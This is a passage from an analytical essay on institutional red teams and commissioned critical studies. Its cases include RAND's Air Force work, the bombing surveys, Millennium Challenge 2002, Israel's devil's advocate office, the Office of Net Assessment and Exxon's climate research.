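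It is harder to say how much of the change RAND caused. Officials were already worried about vulnerability. An Air Force board began to study aircraft shelters in 1952, and Vick and Ashby describe the survival of the bombers as the highest strategic priority of the day. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged in 1954 that the Air Force had modified its plans since their study began and was moving closer to their preferred system. They attributed this to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile, but they had delivered a summary of their own work a year earlier, so it may also have contributed.

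RAND's own writers have sometimes disagreed about what happened. James Digby, a former RAND manager, writes in the RAND essays that the Air Force resisted the recommendations at first and heeded them only around 1960, when Henry Rowen, one of Wohlstetter's co-authors, argued for putting Atlas missiles in underground silos. Builder says the original advice was to rely more on long-range bombers and tankers. That is close to what the Air Force did, but R-266 mainly proposed refuelling on the ground, so that the Air Force would not have to buy so many tankers. The advice seems to have been misremembered as closer to the outcome, which makes the study look more successful than it was.

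Hounshell, who is not a RAND author, thinks the basing study probably had more effect on Air Force policy than any other RAND systems analysis before 1962. He also warns that historians have distorted the picture of RAND by focusing so much on this study. It was one of hundreds, and many of the others had no such effect.

RAND's work on intercontinental missiles met less resistance. Early in 1954 Bruno Augenstein wrote a report arguing that hydrogen bombs would be so powerful and compact that a missile carrying one need not be very accurate. His argument removed a main objection to missiles as a rival to the bomber. A Defense Department committee under the mathematician John von Neumann made similar recommendations shortly afterwards, and the Air Force launched its missile programme in 1955. The committee's support made the idea much harder for bomber enthusiasts to dismiss, although the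 committee was not wholly independent, since RAND had briefed it in 1953.

Other challenges had no such backing. In the 1980s several RAND researchers proposed that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear weapons against many strategic targets, but Strategic Air Command repeatedly rebuffed them. According to Builder, one of its former commanders admitted after the 1991 Gulf War that he had been wrong. Builder was writing for an anniversary, so he chose ideas that had turned out well, although he conceded that other ideas had rested on misjudgments of the future.

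### How relations soured

In the late 1950s RAND began to reach officials above the Air Force. The Strategic Offensive Forces Study of 1958, led by Edward Barlow, made recommendations on future air power for General Thomas White, the Air Force's Chief of Staff. The historian David Jardini calls it a turning point in RAND's relations with the service. William Kaufmann turned his part of the study into a briefing on "counterforce", the idea of aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces rather than its cities. The briefing helped him gain influence with Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961.

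McNamara also hired Charles Hitch, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven from RAND. They brought RAND's methods to the Pentagon, where civilians used them to examine what each service wanted to buy. The Air Force had paid to develop a way of comparing weapons by cost and effect, and its civilian superiors could use it against the Air Force's requests. Some former RAND analysts also disputed the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Air Force continued to press that claim after McNamara had publicly rejected it. Vick and Ashby report that by 1963 the United States had 631 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 100.

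Even before McNamara arrived, the Air Force had sometimes tried to control what RAND released. In the late 1950s, a RAND team studied how a limited nuclear war might begin in Iran. The team's conclusions were unwelcome because official thinking dealt only with an all-out exchange between the two superpowers. The Air Staff delayed the reports but eventually distributed them. Jack Ellis, a member of the team, believes they contributed to a gradual change in strategic thinking.

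Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, made the most direct attempt to tighten control over outside advisers. Congress was pressing the service to spend less on them, and Zuckert issued a directive. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, refused to compromise. In April 1962 Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, reported that Collbohm had offered a choice between giving RAND what it wanted and closing it down at once. Golden wrote bitterly that he had agreed to the old terms "with a gun at our head".

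Collbohm could make this threat because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND and had no ready substitute. A sponsor usually has the advantage because it can take its money elsewhere, but here the analyst could threaten to leave. Officials had earlier sounded Collbohm out about RAND managing the engineering of the missile programme, and he refused, saying that it would change RAND unacceptably. If RAND had helped to build the missiles, it would have had an interest in praising them.

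RAND also looked for other funders. The Atomic Energy Commission already paid for most of the work of RAND's nuclear physicists, although the extra secrecy cut them off from their colleagues. By the late 1960s, RAND's expansion into social welfare research, the subject of Jardini's history of the period, had given it sponsors with no interest in bombers. Having several sponsors makes it less dangerous to offend any one of them, although it also gives an organisation more people to please.

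RAND's analysts also faced resistance from inside the organisation. Builder recalls that a researcher with a radical idea first had to get past specialists whose knowledge it threatened, and then past managers who were nervous about the client. Critics have also questioned whether RAND was independent of the Air Force. Johnson's *A Litany of Horrors*, a hostile review of a book about RAND, reports the charge that RAND promoted the Air Force's interests and so helped to prolong the Cold War. The clash of 1962 shows that RAND would defy its sponsor over the terms of its own work, but it could do that and still share the sponsor's view that the country needed a large nuclear force, which Wohlstetter never questioned.

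### Two surveys of bombing

RAND was advising about a nuclear war that nobody had fought, so neither side could settle the argument with results. After a war, analysts can compare a doctrine's predictions with what happened. American leaders commissioned two large comparisons of this kind, the Strategic Bombing Survey after the Second World War and the Gulf War Air Power Survey after the 1991 war.

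Before the Second World War, American airmen came to believe that bombers could cripple an industrial country by accurately hitting a few vital industries in daylight. In 1944 the leaders of the Army Air Forces proposed a study of how well this had worked against Germany. President Roosevelt asked for one, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey that November. Franklin D'Olier, the president of an insurance company, chaired it. Its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and George Ball, who twenty years later questioned the Vietnam War from inside the government. Its staff of roughly a thousand examined bombed factories and captured records, and interviewed prisoners. President Truman later extended the work to Japan.

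The Survey's summary report on Europe (1945) concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe, which the airmen welcomed, but some of its evidence must have been unwelcome to them. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944, despite years of bombing. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. American crews had suffered terrible losses attacking the ball-bearing industry, the model of a vital target, yet the investigators found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. Bombing lowered civilian morale, but people went on working. The attacks on oil and transport, which came in force late in the war, did most to bring down the German economy.

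Gian Gentile, a historian and US Army officer, argued in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) that the Survey reflected American air doctrine from the start. Air officers had helped to plan it and frame its questions. By his account, the civilians who ran it also accepted the airmen's premise that bombers were best used against the enemy's economy. They could therefore ask whether some industries would have made better targets than others, such as oil rather than ball bearings, but were poorly placed to ask whether strategic bombing had been worth the aircrew, factories and steel devoted to it.

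The best-known defence of the Survey is *Strategic Bombing in World War Two* (1976), a history by the Air Force officer David MacIsaac that predates Gentile's book and gives the Survey's staff much more credit for independence. The air leaders themselves wanted an impartial civilian chairman, because nobody would believe a verdict from their own officers. The staff also recorded failures in enough detail that opponents of bombing have quoted their findings ever since. Galbraith, who led the work on the German economy, later described having to fight officers who disliked his evidence that arms production had gone up.

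Both accounts can be right, because they concern different stages of the work. Air Force assumptions did more to limit the questions than to dictate the answers. If they had dictated the answers, the findings on accuracy and ball bearings would be hard to explain. The investigators tested particular targets rigorously, but they treated the general idea of defeating a country by bombing its economy as something to improve. In the terms used earlier, they challenged parts of the doctrine and worked within the rest.

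Gentile's criticism is strongest for Japan, where a belief in air power does seem to have shaped the Survey's answer. In its summary report on the Pacific war (1946), the Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet declaration of war or an invasion. This implied that conventional bombing and the blockade were already enough to win the war. Paul Nitze, who led that part of the work, was mainly responsible for the conclusion. Gentile and other historians have re-examined the interviews with Japanese leaders and found much weaker support for it than its confident wording suggests.

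The Survey did not turn the airmen against strategic bombing. The Air Force became a separate service in 1947 and built itself around long-range bombers armed with atomic weapons. These weapons also made the Survey's most awkward findings easier to set aside, since accuracy matters less when one bomb can destroy a city. The report was so large and its findings so mixed that both sides could use it. The bomber's supporters quoted the word "decisive", while the bomber's critics in the Navy quoted the failures.

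Donald Rice, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of RAND, commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey in 1991. He chose Eliot Cohen, a civilian scholar at Johns Hopkins University, to direct it. The war had just produced what looked like a triumph for air power. Many airmen believed that precise attacks on Iraq's leadership, communications and electricity could paralyse the state, and Cohen's team had access to the classified records needed to test that belief.

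Thomas Keaney and Cohen published the team's summary report in 1993. They gave air power great credit for controlling the skies and breaking the Iraqi army in Kuwait, but much less for the attacks on the centre, which had disrupted the Iraqi leadership without cutting it off from its forces. Crews had reported destroying many mobile Scud missile launchers, but the team found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. The target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. Much of Iraq's nuclear programme had therefore escaped attack because planners did not know where it was.

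Gentile also examines this survey, which is open to the same suspicion because an Air Force secretary paid for it and picked its director. Its question was how well air power had performed. A study of the whole war might have given more attention to the army's ground attack, or to the sanctions and inspections that followed. But Cohen and his colleagues denied the Air Force its most attractive claim, that bombing the centre of the state could largely replace the slow destruction of an army, which would be hard to explain if the sponsor had dictated the result.

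It is less clear whether the Gulf War findings changed doctrine. The Air Force had good reasons of its own to work on finding mobile missiles and hidden weapons sites, because their survival was embarrassing no matter who reported it. Despite the survey, enthusiasm for paralysing an enemy from the air was still strong when the United States attacked Iraq again in 2003.

### "Rebuilding Iraq"

After that invasion, the Army asked RAND to study the planning for Iraq after Saddam Hussein's fall. The analysts worked for 18 months on a report called "Rebuilding Iraq" and delivered it in the summer of 2005. They wrote a classified version and an unclassified one, which they hoped the Army would let them publish, but the Army withheld it. Michael Gordon of the New York Times made this public in February 2008, in *Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning*.

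The researchers had found fault with nearly every organisation involved in the planning. The White House had failed to settle disputes between departments. The Defense Department had taken charge of reconstruction without the capacity to plan or carry it out. The State Department's preparatory study had not produced a usable plan. General Tommy Franks's headquarters had misunderstood what the military would need to do to secure the country after the regime fell.

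An Army official, Timothy Muchmore, told Gordon that the analysts had taken a broader view than the Army had wanted or asked for. Some of their findings concerned matters outside the Army's responsibility, so they were of limited use in guiding its policies. An army can't reorganise the White House, and a sponsor that pays for lessons it can apply may reasonably complain if it gets lessons for somebody else. But this doesn't explain why people who could have used those lessons couldn't read them, since the Army could have released the unclassified version without agreeing with it.

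Another official, whom Gordon did not name, gave a different reason. Army leaders were afraid of increasing the friction with Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, and of being drawn into the political argument over the war. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits the timing. The report arrived while Rumsfeld was still in office and the occupation was going badly. (Rumsfeld knew RAND well, having chaired its board of trustees in the 1990s.)

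RAND published a version in 2008 as *After Saddam*, by Nora Bensahel and colleagues. The Army had already changed its approach to occupation in December 2006, when it issued a new counterinsurgency manual, prepared under General David Petraeus, that made protecting civilians central to such wars. The Army could therefore change its doctrine during those years, but a senior commander led the change, and it did not require the Army to publish a judgement on its civilian superiors.

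The Army also found criticism from its own officers awkward. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, an official history written by a team of them, faulted decisions by senior commanders. Disagreements inside the Army over its contents delayed its release long after the team had finished the draft. The team were serving soldiers working from the Army's own records, so the disagreements did not arise because outsiders had misunderstood the institution.

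### Independence, allies and the sponsor's interest

The five questions about independence separate these cases less neatly than one might expect.

| | Basing study | Strategic Bombing Survey | Gulf War survey | "Rebuilding Iraq" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Air Force | War Department | Air Force | Army |
| Who set the question? | Air Force, then RAND changed it | Air officers and civilian directors | Air Force secretary and civilian director | Army, then RAND widened it |
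| What access did the analysts have? | Bases, staff and secret plans | Captured records, sites and prisoners | Classified war records | Officials and documents |
| Who controlled release? | Air Force | War Department and White House | Air Force | Army |
| Who received the findings? | Senior Air Force staff | President, War Department and public | Air Force secretary, then public | Army staff |

In every case the analysts worked for a part of the military establishment they were judging, so money does not explain the differences. The analysts' employer does not explain them either. RAND wrote both the basing study and "Rebuilding Iraq" under long-term contracts designed to protect its independence, and both went beyond the question the sponsor had asked. The Air Force acted on much of the basing study, while the Army objected that RAND had exceeded its brief in "Rebuilding Iraq".

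The right to change the question still mattered a great deal. If Wohlstetter's team had answered the question it was given, it would have produced a better list of vulnerable bases. Access mattered too, because only people who knew the war plans could show that the bombers would move into greater danger when war began. The Strategic Bombing Survey had excellent access but kept closer to its sponsors' premises and ended up recommending better targets. Independence allowed analysts to make a fundamental challenge, but it gave the sponsor no particular reason to accept one.

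Powerful allies supplied that reason in some cases. Von Neumann's committee gave weight to the argument for missiles, and McNamara's backing meant that the Air Force could not ignore counterforce or RAND's methods of comparing weapons. The advocates of precise conventional weapons had only a few allies in the Air Force, and waited about a decade. "Rebuilding Iraq" was in almost the opposite position, because the most powerful person with an interest in it headed one of the departments it faulted. An ally can also use the analysts against their original sponsor, as happened to the Air Force in the 1960s, and the sponsor may then trust them less.

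The sponsor's wider interest better explains the Air Force's response to the basing study. Wohlstetter told the Air Force that an enemy could endanger its main asset, and the remedies were largely within its own power. They also gave it a case for more warning systems, bases and money. It accepted the alarming part of the study and rejected the part intended to save money. The missile report threatened the standing of bomber pilots, but it helped the Air Force take command of a new weapon. The service did not have to give up its central mission in either case.

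This explanation has a weakness, because almost any advice a sponsor accepts can look afterwards as if it served the sponsor's interest. Many officers in 1953 thought Wohlstetter was attacking the Air Force, and it took argument to persuade them otherwise. The cases are also few, and much of the evidence for the successful ones comes from RAND. A sharper test would be a commissioned study that led a service to surrender a mission or a large part of its budget, which none of these studies did.

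## How do permanent red teams fare inside armed forces and intelligence services?

RAND's work on bomber bases ended when the Air Force received the report, but a permanent red team has to keep working with the people it has just criticised. In return, its members know the plans in detail, see the commander regularly, and can raise a doubt before anybody has much to lose by listening. Officers from Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the services, told the Defense Science Board that red teams should start work before large sums have been spent on a concept, because people's egos and careers become tied to it after that.

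An internal red team depends on each new commander and each new budget. *Risking critique* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007), written by the chief of staff of the Army's 4th Infantry Division and two members of its red team, describes one example. The division set up a team of three officers a few months before returning to Baghdad, without waiting for the Army, which would not give divisions permanent posts for red teams until 2009 or later. The team existed because the division's current leaders wanted it, and those leaders also decided whose criticism to trust and when to hear it. Other staff officers often saw criticism as a threat to teamwork and speed, a reaction the article compares to a body's "antibodies".

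Even the head of a service can have trouble protecting a red team. In November 2010 General James Amos, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, ordered the Corps to make red teaming permanent. He formed his own team from the Marine officers who had been working in the Army headquarters' red team, which the Army closed in 2011. In *Friendly Fire*, his review of Zenko's book for the defence website War on the Rocks, Frank Hoffman recalled that Amos met persistent resistance. Hoffman had worked with the Marines for nearly thirty years.

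### Why Pentagon red teams fail

When the Defense Science Board reviewed the Pentagon's red teams in 2003, its chairman called their record "mixed at best". The Board blamed loss of independence, vague instructions, isolation from decisions, and leaks. A team that passes its findings to outsiders loses the trust of the people it advises, who then stop sharing information with it. Teams that play an enemy may also fail because they give it American habits of thought or have too few good people to challenge the other side.

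Timing matters too. Leaders often called for a red team only after a project was in serious trouble, when changing course had become painful. But a heavy-handed review at the start can kill a promising idea before anyone has developed it. The Board thought an organisation's culture might matter most, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teams often had a culture hostile to them.

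Its remedy was protection by senior leaders, combined with a process that made them consider the findings seriously, though not necessarily accept them. The Federal Aviation Administration's red team, which tested airport security, lacked such a process. Cancian's (2017) review of Zenko's book *Red Team* notes that the team warned of critical weaknesses before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that the agency's leaders failed to act.

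The Air Force's red team for new technology was a more encouraging example. It was independent of the project offices and had the money and authority to run its own field tests. It counted itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase, for instance by limiting the first production run so that a better version could follow. Several of the Board's better examples concern machines, perhaps because a test can show that a radar fails, while there is no equally quick way to check a belief about how an enemy government will behave. The Board based its list of causes on its members' experience and on briefings from people who ran red teams, not on a count of failures.

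### The Army's red-team school

The Board recommended that military colleges teach red teaming. In 2004 the Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, though a U.S. Army page (2014) dates it to 2006. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, a Pentagon team studying the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had found that groupthink and rigid preconceptions made it hard for American commanders to adapt to insurgents.

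Students learned to examine arguments, reflect on their own biases, counter groupthink, and see a problem as people from another culture might. The Army described the school's mandate as helping them "escape the influence of Western military thought". It nevertheless put the school under the intelligence branch of Training and Doctrine Command, the organisation responsible for Army doctrine. Graduates received a code on their personnel records so that commanders could find trained red teamers.

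In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would withdraw its $2.5 million budget a year later and spend the money on other priorities. Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) quotes his statement that the Army and the wider Defense Department would lose the ability to train red teamers. Red Team Thinking sells such training, so it had an interest in the subject. The school closed in October 2021.

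The Army closed the school while also shutting its Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force, both products of the recent wars, to prepare for Russia and China. It does not seem to have been responding to any particular criticism. Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer, told Coffee or Die Magazine that this was shortsighted, and compared it to the period after Vietnam, when the Army decided it would never fight another counterinsurgency. But an army preparing for Russia and China also makes assumptions that somebody ought to question, so the change of enemy does not by itself explain why the Army no longer needed the school.

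Some red teaming survives. Oren reports that an Army personnel database listed 235 red-team positions in September 2024, across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Those positions may not all be filled by trained people, and most conventional soldiers now get no red-team teaching in their professional education, though Special Operations Command and some cyber courses still offer it. Red teaming appears ten times in the Army's main planning manual, which is more than 400 pages long, and 61 times in the equivalent Marine manual. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that the Marines kept more of the idea. The Navy is building an organisation called the Navy Red Enterprise under its intelligence office.

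Gerber argues that the decline has left war plans largely untested. By her account, many regional headquarters kept small "red cells" to imitate the enemy but disbanded the permanent teams that examined the headquarters' own reasoning. The plans are secret, so outsiders can't check how many untested assumptions they contain. Her best evidence, the Afghanistan and Syria plans of 2013, dates from a time when the school was open and her team was at work, so reopening the school would not be enough, and she does not claim that it would. She wants planners to audit their main assumptions every time they revise a plan, and to review an assumption early if forecasts start to move against it.

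*On Red Team's Closure*, written five years later by an anonymous graduate of the school, logos52, takes the opposite view and calls the closure "100% justified". The writer still treats red teaming as central to his or her work as an analyst, but objects to the school's techniques, which needed trained facilitators and sessions lasting days and could leave commanders hesitating over dangers that might never arise. The writer would have kept about a fifth of the course, mainly the critical thinking, and rebuilt it as short drills. AI models can now produce dozens of alternative views in minutes, and the scarce skill is judging which of them matter.

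The complaint about slowness is plausible, and it comes from someone with no obvious reason to disparage the school. The argument from AI is weaker, because Central Command's planners in 2013 already had the right alternatives but had no order to act on them. A machine that supplied thirty more alternatives would not have changed that.

Hoffman also feared, in *Friendly Fire*, that commanders would leave the hard thinking to red team specialists. The Marine Corps was training about 20 red teamers while some 400 future commanders and planners passed through its schools each year, and he would rather have taught the 400. Gerber and logos52 also want ordinary planners to learn these skills, and Gerber thinks two hours could be enough for beginners. But a planner who has learned to spot a bad assumption still works for the officer who made it, so training doesn't provide the independence that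 a separate team might have.

### Central Command and the dispute over imitating the enemy

Donald Rumsfeld ordered the creation of Central Command's red team in April 2006, three years into the war in Iraq. Its charter clearly allowed it to question its own side. According to a description of the charter in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, quoted by the blog Red Teams, the team was to offer the commander and staff alternative viewpoints, challenge common assumptions, and anticipate the unintended consequences of events and actions.

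In 2010 the team went well beyond war plans and questioned the American policy of isolating Hezbollah and Hamas. Its paper, which the journalist Mark Perry obtained, suggested drawing both groups into the political and security institutions of Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. The United States did not adopt the idea, and no regional commander could have done so alone, because the President set the policy and part of it was a matter of law. The paper shows that the team could reach an unwelcome conclusion and put it in writing. But its appearance in the press was the kind of leak that the Defense Science Board had warned would make a sponsor lose trust in its red team.

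Soon afterwards the services began to argue over whether joint doctrine should describe red teams mainly as a way of imitating and understanding foreigners. There was a case for this, because commanders had misread Iraqi society with serious consequences, and officers in the 4th Infantry Division wanted help predicting how people in Baghdad would interpret American actions. The red team at Army headquarters had spent most of its time on such questions.

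Mulvaney, who had led the Marines in that team, replied in Armed Forces Journal that a red team would be bad at this. It usually had fewer than a dozen members, most of them military generalists, and a short course could not make them experts on a foreign country. He also expected intelligence officers and planners to pick up its techniques before long, which would make a dedicated team redundant.

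Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 backed Mulvaney's call to separate red teams from intelligence, but most red teams now sit in intelligence sections. Oren reports that Air Force operational doctrine gives them two paragraphs and has them represent the enemy during planning. An intelligence officer who plays the enemy well may expose a weakness in a plan, but the job doesn't include asking whether the commander's aims make sense.

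### Millennium Challenge 2002

A team that plays the enemy can still threaten its sponsor's doctrine if it is free to win. In summer 2002, Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. It combined computer simulation with real troops at bases across the United States. The command wanted to test new ideas, including the idea that better information and carefully chosen strikes would let American forces defeat a regional power very quickly.

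In the game, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing "Red" force, which represented the military of an imaginary state on the Persian Gulf.

1. The American "Blue" side moved a fleet into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue meant to attack, and decided to strike first.
2. Blue expected to listen to Red's communications. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft without using the radio.
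3. Red fired a large salvo of missiles at the fleet and sent in small boats, some of them packed with explosives. The missiles overwhelmed the ships' defences. The simulation scored at least 16 warships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier, and Van Riper said it was over within minutes.
4. The controllers suspended play, restored the ships and started again.
5. They then limited what Red could do. They ordered Van Riper to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and forbade him to shoot at the aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore.
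6. Van Riper discovered that his own staff were receiving instructions from the controllers that contradicted his. He gave up command about six days into the game, though he stayed as an adviser.

Van Riper complained in an email to colleagues that the organisers had scripted the game to produce a Blue victory, and the *Army Times* published his criticism that August. His main complaint was that the command would now claim the game had validated its concepts. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, the command's deputy head, denied that anyone had rigged the result. He said Red had been free in some parts of the game and constrained in others so that the experiment and associated exercises could go ahead. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart, arguing that if Blue had stayed dead after the first day, its forces would have spent the next thirteen doing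 nothing.

Pace had a point. Thousands of soldiers had come to practise parachute drops and landings, and sending them home would have wasted most of the money. The outcome also depended on a computer model's estimate of how many missiles would get through, so it did not prove that a real fleet would have sunk. These arguments justify a restart, but not the restrictions that followed. If the defenders may not fire at transport aircraft, the exercise cannot test whether troops could land under fire.

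The Defense Science Board, which had heard Van Riper's concerns, concluded a year later that the game was more a demonstration than an experiment, and that it "precluded free play". Joint Forces Command's representatives told the Board that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it. In its final report, the command acknowledged that it had eventually constrained the opposing force so much that the ending was scripted. The attack on the fleet therefore stayed on the record, but it had little visible effect on the concepts at the time. In 2008 General James Mattis, by then head of the command, told it to stop using "effects-based operations", one of the planning methods tried out in the game, partly because the Israeli army had fared poorly with similar ideas in Lebanon two years earlier.

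### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel's military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate on its staff since the aftermath of the October 1973 war. Before that war, the service believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer on the southern front, wrote that the Egyptian exercise beside the Suez Canal might be cover for an invasion. His superior did not pass the papers on, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

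The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, objected to the government's reliance on a single agency's judgement. Military intelligence then set up a small review department known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, who had headed the service's research division, described the department's work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise the division's papers, write opposing ones, and examine sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers. Kuperwasser was an insider praising the arrangement, but on paper it removes the obstacle that stopped Siman-Tov.

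The devil's advocate department in Israeli military intelligence did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. According to press accounts, the department issued warnings in the weeks before. It is impossible to say how specific the warnings were, or whether decision-makers saw them, without the papers and a record of who received and read them.

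The evidence is better about an ordinary analyst in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman, 2023) reports that Israeli intelligence had a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages, which it called "Jericho Wall". In July 2023 the analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but thought the scenario imaginary. Someone in the same email exchange pointed out that Israel had dismissed a scenario that seemed imaginary fifty years earlier. Bergman and Goldman could not establish whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu or other political leaders had seen the plan.

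If an office that exists to disagree writes an opposing paper on every important assessment, readers learn nothing about the enemy from the fact that it has disagreed. Only the evidence and arguments in the paper can persuade them, and a busy minister may not read that far. A warning from an analyst who normally agrees with the consensus is more informative, though in July 2023 such a warning still failed to persuade.

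### The Office of Net Assessment

Until 2025 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was a good example of a critical office that could last. From 1973 its staff compared American military strength with that of rivals, often looking 20 or 30 years ahead. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until 2015. The director answered to the Secretary of Defense, so no armed service could suppress the office's work.

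In an essay carried by CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, Andrew Krepinevich defended the office, where he had once worked. His examples include the B-1 bomber, which President Carter had cancelled. According to the version published by the Hudson Institute, the office's analysts pointed out that Soviet leaders were obsessed with air attack and sometimes spent more on air defences than on nuclear forces. They argued that building the B-1 would encourage the Soviet Union to keep spending on air defences, which would cost it far more than the bombers would cost the United States. The Reagan administration revived the aircraft in 1981, partly because of this analysis. The advice was original, but it also helped the Air Force get a bomber it wanted.

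The value of the office's other work is harder to judge. The New York Times (2025) reported that the office often took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided and that sometimes produced no tangible or immediate result. Many of its studies were highly classified, and according to Eliot Cohen, who had directed the Gulf War survey, some went to only one or two readers. A small readership reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves few people able to vouch for the work when someone proposes cutting its funding.

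In February 2025 Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was wasting money and neglecting its mission. He asked for its net assessments since 2007 and its contracts over the past decade. On 13 March Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the office. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that civilian staff would move to other work, military staff would return to their services, and officials would cancel the office's research contracts. Hegseth also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would focus resources on the most pressing threats.

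The closure also had a political motive, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The day after the order, a Defense Department account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". The office had given contracts to Stefan Halper, an academic whom the press later identified as an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Congress could reasonably ask what those contracts had produced, as Grassley had for years, but closing the office was not a sensible way to fix its record-keeping.

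Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a lower status and a smaller budget. By then it had lost seven months, and its staff and contractors had seen how quickly a Secretary could dispense with them. Marshall's direct line to the Secretary had protected the office from everyone else in the Pentagon for four decades, but it could not protect the office from a Secretary who wanted to close it.

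### Suppressed, disbelieved or simply unused

People who complain about the fate of red teams often speak of suppression, but few of these cases fit the word.

| Case | What happened to the challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Siman-Tov's papers, 1973 | His superior did not pass them on | Suppressed |
| US aviation security, before 2001 | The agency received warnings and failed to act | Ignored |
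| Millennium Challenge, opening attack | The controllers recorded it and restarted the game | Heard and set aside |
| Millennium Challenge, after the restart | The controllers restricted Red's moves | Question forbidden |
| Central Command, 2013 | Planners acknowledged the alternatives | Heard but unused |
| "Jericho Wall" warning, 2023 | A colonel read it and thought the attack imaginary | Heard and disbelieved |
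| Israeli review department, 2023 | Its papers and readers are not established | Unknown |
| Army school and Office of Net Assessment | The sponsor withdrew staff or money | No particular finding at issue |

The table probably understates suppression, because a successfully buried finding never becomes a known case. Historians know about Siman-Tov's papers only because the war led to an inquiry. Millennium Challenge also belongs partly under suppression, since restricting Red's moves prevented further embarrassing results.

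Findings that are disbelieved need a different remedy from findings that are believed but not used. The colonel who read the warning about Gaza judged it wrong, so delivering it to him by a better route would have changed nothing. He might have needed to say in advance what evidence would change his mind, or to pass the disagreement to someone less committed to the prevailing view. Central Command's planners already accepted that the alternatives were possible. Gerber recalls commanders and planners struggling with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognised that it was valid. Requiring them to record a reason for setting a finding aside, as she proposes, might have been enough.

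## What happens when a company's own researchers find against its products?

When a company's researchers find that a product harms people, they threaten the income that pays for their research. An Army red team that finds fault with a war plan puts no sales at risk. The company's finding can also end up in court. In an American lawsuit, each side must normally hand over relevant documents before the trial, a procedure called discovery, so a study unknown outside the company can become the plaintiff's best evidence. Armed forces rarely face this, because the US government is largely immune from lawsuits over how it plans and fights wars.

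The company usually owns the research too, because employment contracts normally give the employer the rights to whatever its staff produce at work. In-house researchers need permission to publish, whereas university scientists can generally publish anything a journal will accept. The company is the answer to all five questions about an in-house researcher's independence: it hires the researcher, sets the research question, holds the data, approves release and receives the report.

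### Exxon's forecasts of global warming

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, warned the company's top managers that carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere would warm the planet and could harm humankind. The committee he addressed included the chairman, president and senior vice presidents, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business*.

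Exxon responded by paying for more research. In his *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, Garvey (2019) describes joining the company in 1978 and helping to fit a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. At its peak the project cost more than $900,000 a year. His superiors told him that Exxon wanted a "place at the table" when scientists and governments discussed what to do about the climate. Another reason, listed on a slide from 1979, was to form a team that could "credibly carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

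Exxon's scientists also forecast how much the world would warm. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every forecast they could find, 16 in total, from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers written between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside researchers. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in forecasts by independent scientists of the same period.

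Supran and his co-authors report that 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of counting. Ten of the 16 (63%) agreed with the observed rate of warming, within the margins of error. Several forecasts were variants of one another that assumed higher or lower emissions. If each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 (83%) agreed.

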